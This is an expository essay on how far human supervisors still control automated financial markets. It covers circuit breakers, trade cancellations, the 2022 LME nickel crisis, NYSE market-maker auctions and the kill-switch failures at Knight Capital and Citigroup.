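A separate set of circuit breakers covers the whole market. They operate automatically, and nobody can override them. According to NYSE's *Trading Hours*, all trading pauses when the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent from the previous day's close and again at 13 percent, and it ends for the day at 20 percent. During the Flash Crash of 2010, the index was down about 8.5 percent at its lowest, but the circuit breakers then in force required a larger fall and did not operate. The present rule would have paused trading that day, and it did pause trading four times in March 2020.

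People still help to reopen an NYSE stock after a pause. The DMM runs the auction and so helps to choose the price at which trading restarts, and an official can advise when buyers and sellers are far apart. But a DMM's algorithm can also run the auction. According to the SEC, while the floor was closed in the spring of 2020, DMMs ran the vast majority of all their auctions electronically, and the exchange's own system handled between 1 and 3.2 percent of each firm's auctions.

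Floor officials lost more authority. In March 2021, NYSE filed a proposal to abolish the position, which brokers and market makers had held as volunteers alongside their regular jobs, and to give its remaining duties to exchange employees called Trading Officials. NYSE explained that software now handled many situations that had once required an official, and that in others approval had become "pro forma rather than substantive". For example, specialists had not needed approval for trades far from the last price since 2007, though the rule requiring it stayed in the rulebook until 2015, when the exchange deleted it as moot.

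This is an unusually plain admission that some of the exchange's supervisors had come to hold authority in name only, and it fits the rest of the record. However, an exchange that wants to abolish a job has a reason to belittle it. The officials had the right to approve things that software had already prevented or done. Their successors settle small disputes between floor members, approve some announcements about auctions and supervise "unusual situations", which leaves them some room for judgment when something goes wrong.

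### Cancelling trades

An official who cancels a trade doesn't have to be faster than the matching engine. The official can decide in the afternoon, when everyone can see what happened. By the test for supervisors, this power should have survived automation better than the others.

Exchanges have long had rules that let them cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, such as one where somebody typed an extra zero. The rules gave officials much discretion. For ordinary mistakes in one or a few stocks, they typically cancelled trades 10 to 20 percent away from the going price. On 6 May 2010 the exchanges chose a threshold of 60 percent after the event, when everybody knew which trades each possible threshold would cancel.

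The choice left 4,340 trades standing in ETFs alone, at prices between 30 and 60 percent below the 2:40 level, according to the CFTC and SEC. A seller whose price was 59 percent below that level would have got the shares back if it had been 61 percent below.

Professional traders had a different complaint. Suppose a stock falls from $40 and a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15, then sells them on another exchange at $30 as the price recovers. The trader would make $15,000. But $15 is more than 60 percent below $40, so the exchange cancels the purchase. The sale at $30 stands. The trader has now sold 1,000 shares without owning any and must buy them at $40, for a loss of $10,000.

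A trader who knows the cut-off in advance can avoid this by bidding $16.50. A trader who knows only that officials will pick something between 10 and 60 percent faces the risk on any purchase between $36 and $16, so the safest response is to stop buying. Unpredictable cancellation can therefore drive buyers away when prices are falling and buyers are needed.

In September 2010 the SEC approved numerical thresholds for canceling trades. If an event affected more than 20 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 percent away from the earlier price. If it affected between five and 20, they would cancel trades at least 10 percent away. Officials still had to decide which trades belonged to the event and which earlier price to use, but they no longer chose the percentage after the event.

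This did not remove the fear entirely. After the disorderly opening of 24 August 2015, market makers told consultants working for the NYSE that several constraints had kept them from buying more that morning, including concern that exchanges would cancel trades unpredictably. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) therefore recommended aligning the cancellation rules with the Limit Up-Limit Down bands. The market makers had an interest in blaming the rules for their absence, but unpredictable cancellations do give them a reason to hold back. Exchanges changed the rules in 2022 so that a trade inside the bands generally stands.

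Numerical rules such as price bands work only if the numbers are right, and when they fail, someone still has to decide which trades count. On 3 June 2024 a technical fault affected the bands, and shares in Berkshire Hathaway that normally cost more than $600,000 each appeared to trade for $185. The NYSE cancelled the trades. Market specialists quoted by Markets Media questioned the official explanation. One of them, Joe Saluzzi, argued that even wrongly calculated bands could not explain how such trades had happened without first using up the orders at better prices.

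### The nickel market, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) left far more to its staff. It still has its ring, but about 95 percent of trading in its main contracts, which are for delivery of a metal in three months, takes place on an electronic system, LMEselect. In March 2022 the price of the nickel contract more than trebled in three trading days. Staff had the power to stop trading and eventually did. The *Final Notice* (2025), a penalty decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains in detail why they took so long.

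The LME had two kinds of price band. The dynamic band moved with each new order and blocked sudden jumps, such as those from typing errors. The static band was five times as wide and blocked prices too far from a fixed reference point. European law required such automatic protection. Until 7 March 2022, the static band had never blocked a trade in any metal.

The Trading Operations team could move the bands, widen them or switch them off. For several years it had been switching the bands off in volatile markets so that genuine trades could go through. An internal report of October 2021 said it could be "operationally unmanageable" to keep adjusting the bands by hand, but warned that without them a faulty algorithm could push prices far out of line within seconds. Switching off the dynamic band also switched off the static one. The exchange had no written policy on switching off the bands,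 and the team had never consulted senior managers before doing it.

LMEselect opened at 1.00 a.m. London time, and staff in Hong Kong, usually two people, watched it until 7.30.

| London time | Nickel price per tonne | What people at the exchange did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 1.00 a.m. | just under $30,000 | Trading opened. The price soon hit the static band, and Hong Kong staff widened it from $2,350 to $6,000. |
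| 1.14 p.m. | $46,850 | During the day, senior managers considered a price limit or a suspension and decided to wait. |
| 6.59 p.m. | $50,300 | Trading closed. London staff had switched the bands off and on several times. |
| 8 March, 4.49 a.m. | $60,000 | Hong Kong staff switched the bands off and left them off. |
| 5.44 a.m. | $70,000 | A board member had woken at about 5.30 and seen the price on a phone. |
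| 6.08 a.m. | $101,365 | Senior managers had been discussing the market for one minute. |
| 6.33 a.m. | $80,010 | The discussions continued. |
| About 7.30 a.m. | not given | Board members and managers met and decided to suspend trading. |
| 8.15 a.m. | not given | The suspension took effect. |

Nobody involved had all the relevant information. The staff in Hong Kong could see the price and knew that the bands were off. They did not know how worried the managers in London were about margin calls, the demands for cash that a clearing house makes when a member's position loses money. Monday morning's calls came to a record $5.1 billion, and several members paid late. By Monday evening the managers understood that another rise could push several members into default. But they were off duty overnight and hadn't asked the Hong Kong staff to ring them if the price kept climbing. The staff sent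 routine emails about the rise to mailboxes that nobody monitored at night.

Only the managers had the formal authority to judge the market disorderly and suspend it. They could have used it on Monday, but the FCA records that they deliberately chose to wait. Overnight, two junior employees had real authority over the bands, the market's only automatic protection, though they had no written authority to remove them. The managers dealing with the crisis did not realise that morning that the bands were off, and found out on about 9 March.

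Traders were contacting the team in Hong Kong to ask why the system was rejecting their orders. The exchange had trained the team to look for typing errors, faulty algorithms and market abuse, and to let genuine trades through. It had never taught them that a market full of genuine trades could still be disorderly, so they had not lost the skill of recognising one to the machine. It would also be unfair to blame their response on carelessness. One manager told the FCA that the guidance on when to telephone was thin because management did not want to be "prescriptive" and wanted experienced staff to use their judgment.

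The case also differs from the usual picture of a human veto as protection against a machine, because the machine was rejecting the extreme prices and people overrode it to let them in. The FCA found that the price then rose faster than it could have if the bands had worked as designed. Bands alone would probably not have ended the crisis, though, because its largest cause was the interaction with very large private contracts that the exchange could not see.

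Later on 8 March the LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. Margin calls at a price of $80,000 would have come to about $20 billion and probably led several members to default. The LME chose which trades to cancel by their time, not by their price as the American exchanges had in 2010. A sale at about $50,000 on Monday evening therefore stood, even though the LME cancelled one at much the same price made soon after the market opened on Tuesday.

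Cancelling the trades spared those who would have faced the margin calls and took profits from those who had sold at the high prices. Two of the losers, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, sued for about $456 million and $15 million respectively. The High Court dismissed their claims in 2023 and held that the exchange had acted lawfully and within its discretion, as the law firm Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE* recounts. Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024. The judges were deciding whether the LME had the power to cancel the trades and had used it lawfully, not whether cancelling them was wise.

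This veto changed outcomes, since it cancelled a whole morning's trading. But by the time anyone used it, the only options left were mass defaults or cancelling trades that people had made in good faith. A suspension on Monday evening, or a telephone call at 4.49 on Tuesday morning, would have done far less harm.

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900, reduced from £13,208,400 because the exchange settled early. It was the regulator's first fine for a British exchange. The fine was for weak controls, policies and training before the suspension, not for the decision to cancel trades. The nickel market had reopened on 16 March 2022, but the exchange kept it closed during Asian hours until March 2023. The LME has since improved its daily price limits and live monitoring. It also requires weekly reports of large private positions, the part of the nickel market that neither the staff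 in Hong Kong nor the managers in London could see at the time of the suspension.

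## The power to set opening and closing prices

The NYSE floor kept its power over opening and closing prices the longest, because the one-second rule did not cover the auctions that set them. The closing price is especially important because funds use it to value their holdings.

### How a DMM runs an auction

The exchange accepts orders for the 4:00 close from 6:30 in the morning. At 3:50 it begins publishing the imbalance between buy and sell orders, along with two prices. The reference price is the last trade on the exchange, adjusted if necessary to fall within the exchange's best bid and offer. The clearing price is roughly the price at which buying and selling would balance without further orders. After 3:50, most investors can cancel an order for the close only to correct a genuine mistake, and in the last two minutes they cannot cancel at all. Floor brokers can change a special type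 of electronic order until ten seconds before the close.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule* (2022) gives an example with more buyers than sellers, a reference price of $10.00 and a clearing price of $10.10. Suppose buyers want 3,000 more shares than sellers offer at $10.00, 1,000 more at $10.03 and none at $10.10. The DMM can close the stock at $10.10 without trading, or sell 1,000 shares from the firm's own account and close it at $10.03, which is better for the buyers and worse for the sellers. Either way, everyone who bid more than the closing price must get their shares. If the DMM sells and the stock is worth $10.20 the next morning, the firm has lost $170. If it is worth $9.90, the firm has made $130. The DMM therefore has a conflict of interest when choosing the closing price, as specialists did.

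Subscribers to the exchange's data feed can see the imbalance and the two prices. The DMM also sees how many shares investors want to buy and sell at every price, including the hidden part of orders that show only some of their size. The exchange no longer shows the DMM individual orders or the firms that sent them, so a DMM has less information than a specialist did in 2003.

In a manual auction, the DMM reads those totals at the post and picks the price. In an electronic auction, the exchange sends the totals to the firm's algorithm shortly after 4:00, and the algorithm returns a price and any shares the firm will trade. If the DMM can't run the auction either way, the exchange's own system runs it.

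Openings work similarly, but when overnight news moves the price a long way, the DMM publishes a range in which the stock is likely to open, waits for traders to respond, and narrows it. For a stock that closed at $40, a DMM might announce $35 to $37, attract some buyers, announce $36 to $36.50 and open the stock at $36.20. Under the rules, DMMs should open as close to 9:30 as possible, but not be "unduly hasty" when the price has moved far.

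### The morning of 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, many stocks needed this treatment at once. The SEC's staff studied that morning in a research note, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Before the market opened, S&P 500 futures fell 5 percent, the most the rules allowed, and trading in them paused until 9:30.

Nasdaq and NYSE Arca opened their stocks electronically at 9:30. The NYSE had opened 38 percent of the S&P 500 stocks it listed by 9:35, and 86 percent by 9:45. Stocks it had not yet opened could trade on other exchanges, but the company that calculates the S&P 500 generally takes each price from the exchange that lists the stock, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for them.

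If two equally weighted stocks in an index have both fallen 8 percent but only one has opened, the index shows a fall of 4 percent. Something similar happened to the S&P 500. At its lowest, the published index was down 5.2 percent, while the most heavily traded fund that tracks it was down 7.8 percent. The stocks that fund held, valued at prices from all exchanges, were down 8 percent. The published index never fell the 7 percent needed to set off the circuit breakers.

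The DMMs therefore probably prevented a market-wide halt, though the stocks might have traded at different prices if the NYSE had opened them all at 9:30. They would have done so unintentionally, because each was deciding when to open particular stocks and none had authority over the whole market. It is harder to say whether a halt would have helped. The fund hit its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a halt might have delayed the recovery, but it might also have kept some investors from selling at the bottom.

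In the NYSE's reply, Wilson and colleagues said that DMMs had committed 6.4 times their usual amount of money to the opening auctions. Opening share volume in NYSE-listed stocks was about three times the July average, so the DMMs apparently took on roughly twice their normal share of the trading. They were taking real risks while other market makers were pulling back, but the figure doesn't show whether they chose good prices.

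Wilson and colleagues also argued that the slow openings were at most a secondary reason why many exchange-traded funds traded at odd prices that morning. Their best evidence is a fund that held only Nasdaq-listed stocks. All those stocks opened at exactly 9:30, yet the fund traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. Late NYSE openings can't explain that, though they may have made the mispricing worse for funds that held NYSE stocks.

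### The end of Rule 48

Critics blamed Rule 48, which the exchange had invoked that morning. The rule let the exchange suspend the duty of designated market makers to publish price ranges before the opening. Fox Business' *NYSE Seeks To Eliminate Rule 48 By Revising Existing Rules* described it as letting market makers delay an opening in volatile markets, but they could already do that without it.

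The suspension probably made the opening faster. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Partial* (2016), prices had moved enough in 638 stocks, about 19 percent of those listed, to require a range approved by a floor official, after which the DMM had to wait before opening the stock. Traders still had some information during the suspension. *Man vs Machine* (Comerford, 2015), an analysis for the brokerage Instinet, reported that the firm had received indications before the opening for most NYSE-listed stocks.

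A limit on the algorithms was probably a bigger obstacle. The exchange's systems stopped a DMM from opening a stock electronically if more than 100,000 shares were due to trade or if the price had moved too far, which meant more than a dollar for a stock between $20 and $50. When the whole market falls 5 percent, a typical $40 stock falls by two dollars without any news of its own. On 24 August, 1,682 stocks were outside the limits, about half of those on the exchange. The limits reserved difficult openings for people, who that morning had to open all these stocks by hand at the same time. They had the same problem as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior.

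In July 2016 the SEC approved rules that abolished Rule 48 and gave algorithms a larger role in opening stocks. On an ordinary day, an algorithm could open a stock up to 4 percent from its reference price, with higher limits on volume. If S&P 500 futures had moved more than 2 percent by 9:00, the price limit doubled and the volume limit disappeared. Under these rules, only 573 stocks would have needed a manual opening on 24 August 2015. Reuters (2016) reported that the new procedures were due to start the following Monday, 12 September.

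The NYSE promotes its floor on the grounds that human judgment is most useful in turbulent markets, yet it gave the algorithms more freedom on turbulent days. These positions are partly compatible, because most of the 1,682 stocks had probably just fallen with the market, and DMMs can give more thought to 573 hard cases. But the extra freedom also meant that a stock could open 7 percent down without anyone considering whether the price made sense.

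### How many auctions people still run

When the exchange closed its floor in March 2020, it loosened the limits again. Algorithms could run an opening or closing auction at a price up to 10 percent from the last one, whatever the volume, and DMMs soon ran nearly all their auctions that way. The exchange kept the looser limits after DMMs began returning in June. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2021) made them permanent and gives the share of auctions that DMMs ran electronically:

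| Auctions run electronically by DMMs | February 2020 | July to October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All openings | 85.9% | 96.0% |
| Openings of S&P 500 stocks | 75.9% | 89.6% |
| All closings | 57.0% | 90.9% |
| Closings of S&P 500 stocks | 5.5% | 53.6% |

In February 2020, DMMs still closed almost 95 percent of the largest companies' stocks by hand. By that autumn, the figure was about 46 percent.

The February figure exaggerates how often DMMs wanted to intervene. The old rules forbade an electronic close if more than 100,000 shares were due to trade, a volume that must have been routine for large companies. Once DMMs could choose, they gave slightly more than half of those auctions to their algorithms. They kept the rest even though the floor was short of staff, which suggests they thought their presence was worth something in the biggest stocks. However, a DMM who runs an auction by hand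 may still pick the price the algorithm would have picked.

If the proportions of late 2020 still hold, people run about one opening in 25 and one closing in 11. Those figures are six years old. The true proportions could now be higher if DMMs went back to more manual auctions once the floor was fully staffed, or lower if better algorithms took over more of the large closings.

The exchange met more resistance over auctions that follow a trading pause, where it also wanted to let algorithms reopen stocks up to 10 percent from the last price. The SEC asked whether to allow so large a move without human intervention, and the exchange reduced the limit to 5 percent. A DMM must run the auction by hand if the price would move further than that, or if trading was halted for company news.

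The NYSE has its own evidence for keeping people in these auctions. Its *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) compared how stocks reopened from price-band pauses before and after DMMs returned from several weeks of remote work in January 2021. Reopening prices were closer to subsequent trading once the DMMs were back, and the exchange credited human judgment. But volume and volatility had risen at the same time, so the comparison is weak. Meanwhile, the exchange was arguing in its rule filings that more electronic openings and closings had not made prices worse.

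The SEC's 2021 order also ended floor brokers' right to call out orders for the closing auction. In February 2020, oral orders made up only 0.1 percent of floor brokers' orders for the close and less than 0.01 percent of all orders in the auction, but the exchange had delayed every electronic close until 4:02 because of them. Floor brokers still remained important to the close. In October 2020, they sent 38.8 percent of the orders meant only for that auction, all electronically.

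The exchange had created a new supervisor for the oral orders, called a Regulatory Trading Official, to rule on whether a shouted bid or offer counted. The SEC approved the position in April 2020, when the floor was closed. Oral orders never returned to the close, so these officials were supervisors in name only. They never had to make a ruling before the 2021 order abolished the position.

### The limits on the closing price

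DMMs still had wide discretion over the price when they ran a closing auction, and in September 2021 the exchange proposed to restrict that discretion. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed* (2021), the DMM would have had to choose a price between the reference price and the clearing price. The exchange's systems would also have blocked the DMM from trading more than the unmatched quantity at that price. In the earlier example, a DMM who closed the stock at $10.03 could have sold at most 1,000 shares.

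One of the DMM firms, GTS (2022), told the SEC in March 2022 that it had "serious concerns" and wanted the proposal rejected. The exchange withdrew the proposal six weeks later. In July it submitted a milder version, which the SEC approved that September. The milder version kept the price range but left the quantity to the DMM. It also excluded the DMM's own orders from the calculation of the clearing price, so a DMM could not move the range by placing orders.

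The DMM in the example can therefore close the stock anywhere from $10.00 to $10.10. If buyers and sellers are in balance, the clearing price equals the reference price, and the DMM has no choice.

The exchange argued that this would change very little. From January 2021 to mid-June 2022, DMMs had already set 95.6 percent of closing prices inside such a range, and almost three quarters of the rest were only a cent or two outside it. By these figures, DMMs had rarely needed the discretion the rule took away.

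The same figures could also mean that supervisors lose the only part of their discretion that counted. Discretion is supposed to matter in a few unusual cases, and a rule that permits the usual 95.6 percent and forbids the rest may remove it from exactly those cases. Roughly 1.2 percent of closing prices were more than two cents outside the range, which would be around 40 a day with about 3,400 securities on the exchange.

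To choose between these readings, we need to know whether the prices outside the range were good. The exchange reported that prices inside it were 11.3 percent closer, on most days, to the average price in the last two minutes of trading. But one end of the range is normally the price of the last trade, so prices inside it will tend to be close to recent trading. If late news or a wave of orders justified a different price, the DMM's correction would look like a mistake by this measure. Some of the prices outside the range may also have served the DMM's firm better than its customers, and the SEC approved the change partly to protect against manipulation.

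When an imbalance is extreme, the exchange can also suspend the 4:00 deadline and invite more orders, which can move the clearing price and with it the range. This returns some discretion to the exchange's staff, but not to the DMM.

For the shares of ordinary companies, the exchange's reading seems more likely, if only because so many of the exceptions were tiny. For exchange-traded funds and similar products, the exchange has since conceded that the range can force a DMM to set a bad price. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate* (2026) gives the example of a fund whose holdings are worth $25.00 a share. Other exchanges are quoting $24.98 to buy and $25.02 to sell. Few people trade the fund on the NYSE, where the last trade was at $25.25. There are more buyers than sellers, and the clearing price is $25.30. The DMM therefore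 has to close the fund between $25.25 and $25.30, at least 1 percent above what it is worth. Before the 2022 rule, the DMM could have sold shares to those buyers and closed the fund near $25.00.

The exchange therefore filed an exception in February 2026. A DMM may now close such a product outside the range based on the firm's own estimate of what the product's holdings are worth. The firm must have procedures for documenting and supervising the estimate and each decision to use it, and the exchange expects firms to use the exception "sparingly". This is a rare case of an exchange giving back discretion it had taken away. But the estimate will presumably come from software, so the discretion belongs to the DMM's firm and not necessarily to a person on the floor.

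Another recent change affects the reference prices for openings and for auctions after halts. The exchange proposed it in August 2025, according to an SEC notice, and filed a version that took effect in February 2026. According to PRIA's *NYSE Sharpens Auction Price Calculations for Fairness* (2026), the exchange will normally base the reference price for an opening on that day's latest trade of at least one standard lot on any exchange. It will use the previous day's close only if there is no such trade and no usable quote. The exchange planned to have the new calculation running by the third quarter of 2026.

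The change in reference price affects which openings need a person. Suppose a stock closed at $50, traded at $44 before the opening because of bad news, and is about to open at $44.10. It has fallen almost 12 percent from the previous close, which requires a published price range and a manual auction. If the opening price is compared with the latest trade instead, the stock has barely moved and the algorithm can open it. The change will probably reduce the number of manual openings further.

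### The auctions that never took place

On 24 January 2023 the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions in 2,824 of its 3,421 securities. According to the SEC's order penalising the exchange (SEC, 2026), the failure began the night before. After maintenance work, staff meant to shut down the backup trading system but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. At about 11 p.m. an automatic check on the backup system failed. Staff knew the maintenance was unfinished and assumed this was the only reason. They manually marked the check as resolved without investigating fully or asking a supervisor. In doing so they overrode an automatic system that was correct, as people also did in the nickel market.

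The main system started just after midnight while the backup was still running. At about 1 a.m. the backup sent a price of zero for each of the 2,824 securities to the feed that combines prices from all exchanges. The main system's software treated any NYSE price on that feed as a sign that the day's opening auction had already happened. Staff noticed that both systems were running, shut down the backup and restarted the main system, but the false information came back after the restart. By 3:33 a.m. they believed they had fixed everything.

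At 9:30 the main system skipped the auctions and went straight to continuous trading. It cancelled the orders investors had placed only for the auction and matched the rest. One company's share price swung by more than 27 percent within milliseconds. In 84 securities, the first trades were so far from prices elsewhere that they soon triggered trading pauses under the price bands.

The exchange's staff looked into the pauses and concluded that the systems were working. At 9:48 the exchange announced "STATUS: NORMAL". Staff discovered at about 10:09 that some auctions had not taken place, and at 10:53 they were still trying to work out how many.

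The DMMs lost their authority over those 2,824 opening prices because a computer had recorded the auctions as finished, not because a rule had taken it away. In 2003 a missing auction would have been obvious at every post, because the specialist had to run it. By late 2020 algorithms were running 96 percent of openings, and in 2023 the exchange's staff monitored whether a stock was open but not whether it had opened through an auction. Some DMMs may have noticed the problem early, but the staff who announced that all was normal did not know about it.

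DMMs helped afterwards by holding successful auctions to reopen the 84 paused securities. The other 97 percent of the affected securities had opened without a pause, so most stocks evidently didn't need an auction that morning to start trading at a tolerable price. Because of the exceptions, the exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades and paid its members over $5.77 million for their losses. In March 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

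The exchange now checks that its opening auctions have taken place, and the main system keeps its own record of them. Staff can still override a failed system check, but only after a second person approves the override.

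## The power to shut down an algorithm inside a trading firm

Exchanges can halt a market, but the orders come from banks, brokers and trading firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without an algorithm is now the exception at these firms. A firm's own staff are best placed to stop a faulty algorithm because they can cut it off before its orders reach anyone else.

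Suppose an algorithm has to buy 10,000 shares at about $40. It splits the parent order into small child orders and sends them out over the day. Before each child order leaves the firm, software checks it against limits on price and size. A hard block stops an order, while a soft block stops it only until the trader confirms it. Other software tracks the trades and alerts a human monitor if something looks wrong, such as the algorithm having bought 12,000 shares. The monitor or the trader can then use the kill switch, which cancels the algorithm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. It doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns the extra 2,000 shares.

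People come last in this chain. They deal with the errors that the limits did not stop, and by then the algorithm is already trading.

### What the rules require

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, for brokers and dealers with direct access to a market. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), mostly concerns automatic limits and doesn't mention a kill switch. A firm's controls must reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The firm must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

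The European Union's standard asks much more of people. It is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. It requires similar automatic limits, and also the following:

- The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem.
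- The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately.
- Staff must have the skills to manage the algorithms, and the firm must keep training and evaluating them.
- Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders.
- The firm must test whether people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours. (The London Metal Exchange had no such arrangement for its managers on the night of the nickel crisis.)

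RTS 6 therefore covers most of what a supervisor needs for real authority: a view of the problem, the skill to judge it and the freedom to act. It can't guarantee enough time, but it includes a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee switches it back on. That employee has time to decide whether to restart the algorithm because it isn't trading.

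### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. In the summer of 2012 it was preparing for a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces what went wrong to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

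The old code, called Power Peg, sent out child orders and counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked without it. Knight's new code in 2012 reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete the old code first. On 27 July technicians began installing the new code on eight servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

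| New York time | What the system did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | It began sending emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before the market opened. | Nobody acted on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. | Senior staff saw a large position building up. |
| After 9:30 a.m. | The orders continued. | Technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. |
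| After the attempted fix | Those seven servers began to run Power Peg on incoming orders as well. | Staff went on looking for the cause. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stopped. | Knight had to start getting rid of what it had bought and sold. |

The emails were a missed chance, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived.

Staff had been slow to act, and their attempted fix then made the fault worse. They removed the update, which was the only thing preventing the fault on seven servers. Removing it was a sensible first guess, because the system had failed just after the update.

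In 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. At that rate it would have made more than 7,000 trades in five seconds, the time RTS 6 later allowed for an alert. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

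The staff who saw the position had little information about it. The trades collected in an account for executions that the system couldn't match to an order. That account also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the trades came from. Knight's main monitoring program gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them.

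If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. Software that stopped trading at the limit would have prevented almost all of the loss. Knight had an automatic shutdown of this kind for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router that failed.

Cancelling trades afterwards didn't save Knight. Few were far enough from the earlier price to qualify for cancellation under the 2010 rules, and the NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight was bound by the rest, including many that had moved prices substantially. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

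Knight's supervisors had formal authority, but their reviews did not change the outcome. The Market Access Rule had applied to the firm for about a year. Compliance staff had reviewed Knight's controls and found them satisfactory, but they never considered that the router itself might malfunction. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The firm had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

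Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC criticized Knight for, among other things, giving technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. No one needed to understand Power Peg to disconnect the router at 9:35, but someone had to decide to stop it before finding out what was wrong.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

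Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm made a mistake that was far larger on paper but cost about a tenth as much. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, described what happened in penalty notices in May 2024.

On a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order. The tool for building the basket was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader typed the order straight into the order system. The system had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

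The trader did check the size, in a field that normally showed the basket's value. That morning the price feed behind it was down, and the software used a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of them were hard blocks. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading. One of these was about the size of the whole basket, but because of the missing price it showed only that the total could not be found. The trader overrode the soft warnings. A last window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

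The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Nothing stopped until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

(The last four values add up to $1.4 billion less than the first. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, so the table probably leaves those out.)

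Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 percent from its previous close. Two groups at Citigroup were responsible for spotting this kind of problem. The team that normally monitored the firm's own algorithms was on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on that desk's monitoring system. The staff there didn't pass them on. They were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, telephoning other trading desks and reading the newswires to find out what had caused the fall.

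The second group monitored markets for disorder, but its system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. At 9:31 the group emailed the desk covering for the absent team. Nobody answered, and the group followed up four hours later.

The trader had already found the error. At 9:07 the trader opened a different system to check a colleague's booking, expecting to see that the desk stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares. Instead, it showed that the desk stood to lose from rising prices on $800 million of shares, and the amount was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, about 14 minutes after it began to trade. The monitors emailed 20 minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

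### What software stopped and what people stopped

The designated monitors stopped none of the basket. Software stopped about 94 percent of it by value, and the trader stopped the rest, except for the $1.4 billion already sold.

This overstates how well the software worked. The software stopped $7 billion partly because some markets were closed for the holiday. A missing price had also disabled the two displays most likely to expose the error. The hard blocks checked each order separately, so they let through dozens of orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars each. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but nobody had installed it in London. By 2022 its limit was $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the entire basket.

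Staff had also weakened the software's controls. The PRA found that traders had changed a limit on the size of automatic quotes 985 times in about a year without the required approval. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5%. Staff raised that threshold to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistaken order. The staff in Hong Kong who switched off the nickel market's price bands had the same motive. Limits interrupt trading most often when markets are moving, which is also when an error does the most damage.

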